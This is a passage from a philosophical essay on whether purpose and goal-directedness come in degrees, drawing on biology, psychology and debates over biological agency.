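The same reasoning would show that nobody is bald. A full head of hair has about 100,000 hairs, and losing one never makes a person bald, so a person could lose them all and still not be bald. Since some people are bald, the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Some think that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, though nobody can find out what it is. Others think that "this person is bald" becomes true by degrees. If each lost hair makes it only a thousandth of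 one per cent truer, losing all 100,000 makes it completely true.

Another approach is to call a case clear if every reasonable way of making "bald" precise gives the same result. Suppose any cutoff between 5,000 and 30,000 hairs is reasonable. Someone with 200 hairs is bald whichever cutoff we choose, and someone with 90,000 isn't. The choice matters only for people in between. Okasha similarly says that the distinction between animals that really have beliefs and desires and those that only seem to can have borderline cases and still have clear ones on either side. So a blurred boundary may let us choose what to call a thermostat, but it doesn't let us say that a stone is hunting or that a cat never hunts.

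The claim that a small change can never create a purpose is also doubtful. If there is a one-millimetre gap in the wire from a torpedo's sensor to its rudder, the torpedo won't turn when the ship does until someone closes the gap. On a definition based on feedback, closing it gives the torpedo a purpose.

But the response could also grow gradually. In the earlier formula for a machine that corrects its aim, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *g*. At *g* = 0 the error never shrinks, and at *g* = 0.001 it takes about 700 corrections to halve. The boundary at zero is exact, but a torpedo barely past it would never hit a moving ship. People who call a torpedo target-seeking mean that it responds strongly enough to have some chance of success, and "strongly enough" is vague.

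Evolution has produced a real row of this kind, since animals usually differ only slightly from their parents. Some biologists infer from this that bacteria must have a little of whatever makes people goal-directed. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, object that flight also evolved gradually, yet the wingless ancestors of birds couldn't fly even a little. An ability can therefore evolve gradually from ancestors that lacked it entirely. Whether bacteria resemble those wingless ancestors or the first clumsy fliers depends on what bacteria can do, which we can't infer from their place in the row.

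### Measuring purpose instead of drawing a line

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says he doesn't find it helpful to sort things into agents and non-agents by fixed criteria. We could instead measure how goal-directed something is, just as a nurse can record that a child is 131 centimetres tall without deciding whether the child counts as tall.

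This works for height because everyone agrees what to measure, but there are several candidates for measuring purpose. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) measures how well a system solves problems, including by giving up short-term progress for a later gain. A cat may walk away from a bird to reach a gap in the fence, but a marble caught in a small dip on the side of a bowl stays there because it would have to go up before it could go down.

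Different scales can rank the same things differently. A thermostat that always switches correctly is more reliable than a mouse that heads for cheese four times out of five. Dickinson's two tests check whether an animal responds to changes in the value of a reward and in how to get it. The thermostat passes only the first, so if the mouse passes both, it would rank higher on that scale.

| Scale | Stone | Thermostat | Mouse |
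|---|---|---|---|
| How well a goal predicts each choice (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Share of Dickinson's tests passed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The thermostat is ahead on prediction and the mouse on learning. We could combine the scales by giving prediction a weight *w* and learning a weight 1 − *w*:

thermostat: *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

mouse: 0.28*w* + (1 − *w*)

The mouse and the thermostat score the same when *w*, the weight on prediction, is about 0.41. The mouse scores higher if we give prediction less weight than that, and the thermostat scores higher if we give it more. So measuring degrees means we have to choose weights instead of a cutoff. But the stone comes last whatever weights we use.

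A scale also has to separate willingness from ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that estimates what a system is capable of and compares its behaviour with the best it could have done. Suppose a healthy mouse collects six pieces of cheese out of a possible ten, while an injured mouse collects four, the most it can manage. The injured mouse is less successful but makes fuller use of its abilities.

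Rajcic and Søgaard ask how strong a want has to be, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese. We can deal with the first question by reporting the want's strength on a scale, but a scale can't resolve the second, because that question is about which want to measure.

### Which methods of control work?

The biologist Michael Levin proposes using experiments to determine a system's place on the spectrum. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability", based on what methods can change their behaviour.

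| System | What can change its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Altering its parts |
| Thermostat or similar regulator | Changing its setting |
| Animal | Signals, rewards and training |
| Person | A reasoned argument |

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that overestimating a system is no worse than underestimating it, because either mistake makes us less effective at dealing with it. For example, we would waste time arguing with a clock or trying to make a dog sit by operating on its brain.

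This approach is appealing because Martians could try the same methods and compare results. But the methods don't sort systems as neatly as the table suggests. Turning an alarm clock's dial changes when it rings without altering its parts, yet the clock corrects no errors. A voice-controlled lamp responds to words but not to reasons. We would have to find out why a method works, and so ask again what is inside the system.

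The axis also measures how easily others can redirect a system, which isn't the same as how purposeful the system is. A fanatic whom no argument can persuade, for example, may still pursue one goal for a lifetime.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, complain that Levin's writing leaves it unclear whether cells and tissues really have goals or only behave as if they did. They prefer a firmer cut. Their test is to imagine isolating a living thing and putting it back somewhere else in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and, where applicable, reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. A beehive passes, and beekeepers move hives routinely. A liver fails, because it would die unless a surgeon connected it in the right place. (The words "where applicable" matter, since a neutered cat still hunts.)

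Whether something passes the test depends on its environment. Autonomous retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that carry instructions for the proteins that copy them to other places in the genome. They pass the test inside a cell. Other retrotransposons lack these instructions and pass only if autonomous ones are present to supply the proteins. Bourrat and Barron admit that deciding what belongs to a thing's normal environment is partly arbitrary. But once we have specified the environment, the answer is no longer up to us, just as an object's velocity is not up to us once we have chosen a reference frame.

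### One kind of thing or several?

Gold is a standard example of a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows the melting point of all pure gold. White things aren't a natural kind, because studying chalk teaches us very little about polar bears.

Okasha suspects that goal-directed processes may be more like the white things. An embryo's development, temperature regulation, migration and writing an article all tend to reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but this resemblance may be superficial. Okasha notes that "goal-directed" isn't a technical term in biology, although neuroscientists and psychologists often use it.

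A shared mechanism, such as the inner representation of a goal that Okasha considers, would count against this suspicion. So would a finding about one process that also holds for the others.

Some findings do carry over from one kind of system to another. In a shower with a long pipe, the water responds late to the tap, so people often turn it too far one way and then too far the other. In some patients with heart failure, blood takes longer than usual to travel from the lungs to the sensors that regulate breathing. Their breathing can then grow deeper and shallower in a regular cycle. The same mathematics of delayed feedback applies to both. Similarly, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) used one account of overshooting for machines and for patients with damage to the cerebellum.

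This is good evidence that systems controlled by feedback form a kind. But that kind includes the thermostat and perhaps the Sun, and it is less clear whether it includes a person writing an article. A scientific kind need not match the everyday word that led people to it. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish once they knew more about them, and biologists could revise "goal-directed" in the same way. They might also find that the term covers two or three kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals. Each would still be a real kind, so classification wouldn't become a matter of taste.

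Okasha offers another explanation, that people group these processes together because they all provoke the same reaction in us. A firefly's display and a tadpole's change into a frog may have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone aiming at a result.

### Seeing purpose in triangles and rocks

There is good evidence that people see purpose too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and out of a box. They asked 34 of them simply to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Most of the others told a story about characters, in which, for example, the large triangle chased the small one.

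In a 1999 study, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked American schoolchildren and adults why some prehistoric rocks were pointy. They could choose a physical explanation, that bits of material had piled up over a long time, or a purpose, such as letting animals scratch themselves when they itched. Adults preferred the physical explanation, but young children tended to choose the purpose.

Adults seem to suppress the habit of seeing purpose instead of losing it. In a 2020 experiment that DiFrisco and Gawne discuss, Roberts and colleagues asked people to judge sentences such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". They mixed these with sentences that described a genuine purpose, such as one about schools existing to help people learn. In one condition, people had to answer in under 3.2 seconds. Even people who rejected the false purposes when they had time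 accepted some of them when they had to hurry. The gap between hurried and unhurried answers was larger among non-religious participants.

Evolution could have favoured such a habit even if it usually led to mistakes. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass costs 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a leopard costs 100. If *p* is the probability that the rustle is a leopard, running is worthwhile when

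100*p* > 1

or when *p* is above 1 per cent. If leopards cause 2 in every 100 rustles, an animal that always runs pays 100 units per hundred rustles, while one that never runs pays 200. The animal that always runs is wrong 98 times out of 100, but the other two times there really is a leopard.

If anything, this explanation of the habit suggests that some purposes are real. Treating a leopard as something that is *after* you is useful because the leopard, unlike a falling rock, will change course when you do.

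We make the same kind of mistake when we see faces in pebbles and clouds, but that doesn't mean people don't have faces. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) describes a pebble with natural markings that look like a face. It was found in a South African cave at least 32 kilometres from where it formed, and an early relative of humans may have carried it there about three million years ago because of those markings.

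The bias does show that an impression of purpose isn't enough to establish purpose. Varella's example is the "sailing" stones of Death Valley in California, which leave long, nearly straight tracks, as if they were heading somewhere. Researchers found that light winds and thin sheets of melting ice push them along. Similar scrutiny of a cat stalking a bird would show that the cat changes direction when the bird does, and stops doing so when it can no longer sense the bird.

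In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that even Heider and Simmel's students detected real purpose but put it in the wrong place, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story. In the terms used earlier, the triangle's chase has a derived purpose. The students couldn't test for any other sort, because they couldn't move the circle in a finished film to see whether the triangle followed.

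### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists hold that all organisms have agency, a capacity to pursue goals of their own, and that biology has neglected it. DiFrisco and Gawne use the psychological evidence to support a broader claim, that agency isn't an empirically meaningful property. They argue that goal-directedness in most organisms is just adaptation, which natural selection explains, and that some animals with complex nervous systems also represent goals mentally. In their view, this leaves nothing for a more general notion of agency to explain.

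They ask what the goal of a stem cell is. If it turns into a muscle cell, someone could say this was its goal, but if it dies, someone could equally say it was aiming at death. The explanation is circular unless we can identify the goal by something other than the outcome. They add that an experimenter can't predict when healing will fail, or work out which chemical signals to block, from the claim that a body heals a wound because it pursues healing.

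DiFrisco and Gawne also discuss the bacterium *E. coli*, which switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. If we call this a decision, they don't see how we can avoid calling some chemical mixtures agents too, since these also switch between stable patterns as conditions change.

These are good objections to using "agency" as an explanation, but Ball answers that the word names something to be explained. Similarly, "photosynthesis" names a process that chemists explain by the absorption of light and the movement of electrons, and the word is still useful. Ball adds that natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular fox will turn or whether it will give up. But Okasha, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks "agency" is often only a fancy name for flexible behaviour.

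DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they say we can attribute a goal unrelated to reproductive success only to someone who can tell us about it. A cat will chase a spot of light across the floor. Its owner can discover that it is following the spot by moving the spot, without a report from the cat or any information about its reproductive success. DiFrisco and Gawne could call the chase a misfire of behaviour that evolved for hunting, and they would probably be right about its origin, but the cat is still chasing the light.

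*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that biologists should identify goal-directedness before trying to explain it. Some birds inherit their song and others learn it. If we define goal-directed behaviour as the product of a genetic program, as Mayr did, we rule out learned songs before anyone has investigated them.

Hill and colleagues suggest looking for actions that can go wrong, and blood clotting is one of their main examples. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury itself. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury to a blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a "marker" for the injury. The marker can also appear without an injury, on a fatty deposit in an artery. A clot may then form where there is no bleeding to stop, and block the artery.

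They find the same arrangement in eating. Food can take hours to nourish the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. A stretched stomach helps end the meal much sooner. Markers also make deception possible, as when the Venus flytrap attracts flies by smelling like food. In *Biological mistake theory and the question of function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) call mistakes a unifying feature of biological research. If a finding about markers in clotting leads biologists to look for markers elsewhere, and they keep finding them, that carry-over would count against Okasha's doubts.

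However, we can't identify a goal from mistakes alone. A clot on a fatty deposit is a mistake if clotting is for stopping blood loss, but not if it is for responding to a particular sequence of amino acids. This is the same problem as the frog and the pellet. Hill and colleagues say a response is correct if it allows effective action in the environment, and they assume from the start that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and avoiding predators.

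### Does someone have to value the result?

John Searle would have objected to that assumption, since he thought that hearts have functions only because people value life. By the same reasoning, a clot in an artery is a mistake only because someone values the life it threatens.

Others find the standard in the organism. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that all organisms set and pursue their own goals because of how living matter produces and maintains itself, and that this requires neither consciousness nor intentions. Hill and colleagues likewise deny that their standard depends on value judgements. Fulda agrees in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that agency involves norms, and says that a scientific account has to naturalise them.

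We can test Searle's claim by changing what the observer values. Penicillin kills many bacteria by stopping them from building their cell walls properly, so they burst. A doctor treating an infection is pleased and a technician trying to grow the bacteria is annoyed, but they agree about what the wall was for and that it failed. The gardener and the neighbour who wants salad, by contrast, disagree about whether a dandelion is a weed because they want different things.

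Searle could reply that the doctor and the technician both adopted the bacterium's survival as a standard for the sake of description, as a chess commentator can call a move good for Black while hoping White wins. That is a fair description, but it means they only have to know which standard they are using and don't have to value the bacterium's survival.

Sometimes more than one standard is available, as with the octopus that dies guarding her eggs. DiFrisco and Gawne discuss a similar case, the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. They say that only counting offspring can settle whether this behaviour is adaptive. That is true as biologists define "adaptive", but counting offspring can't show that reproduction rather than survival is the right standard for purpose.
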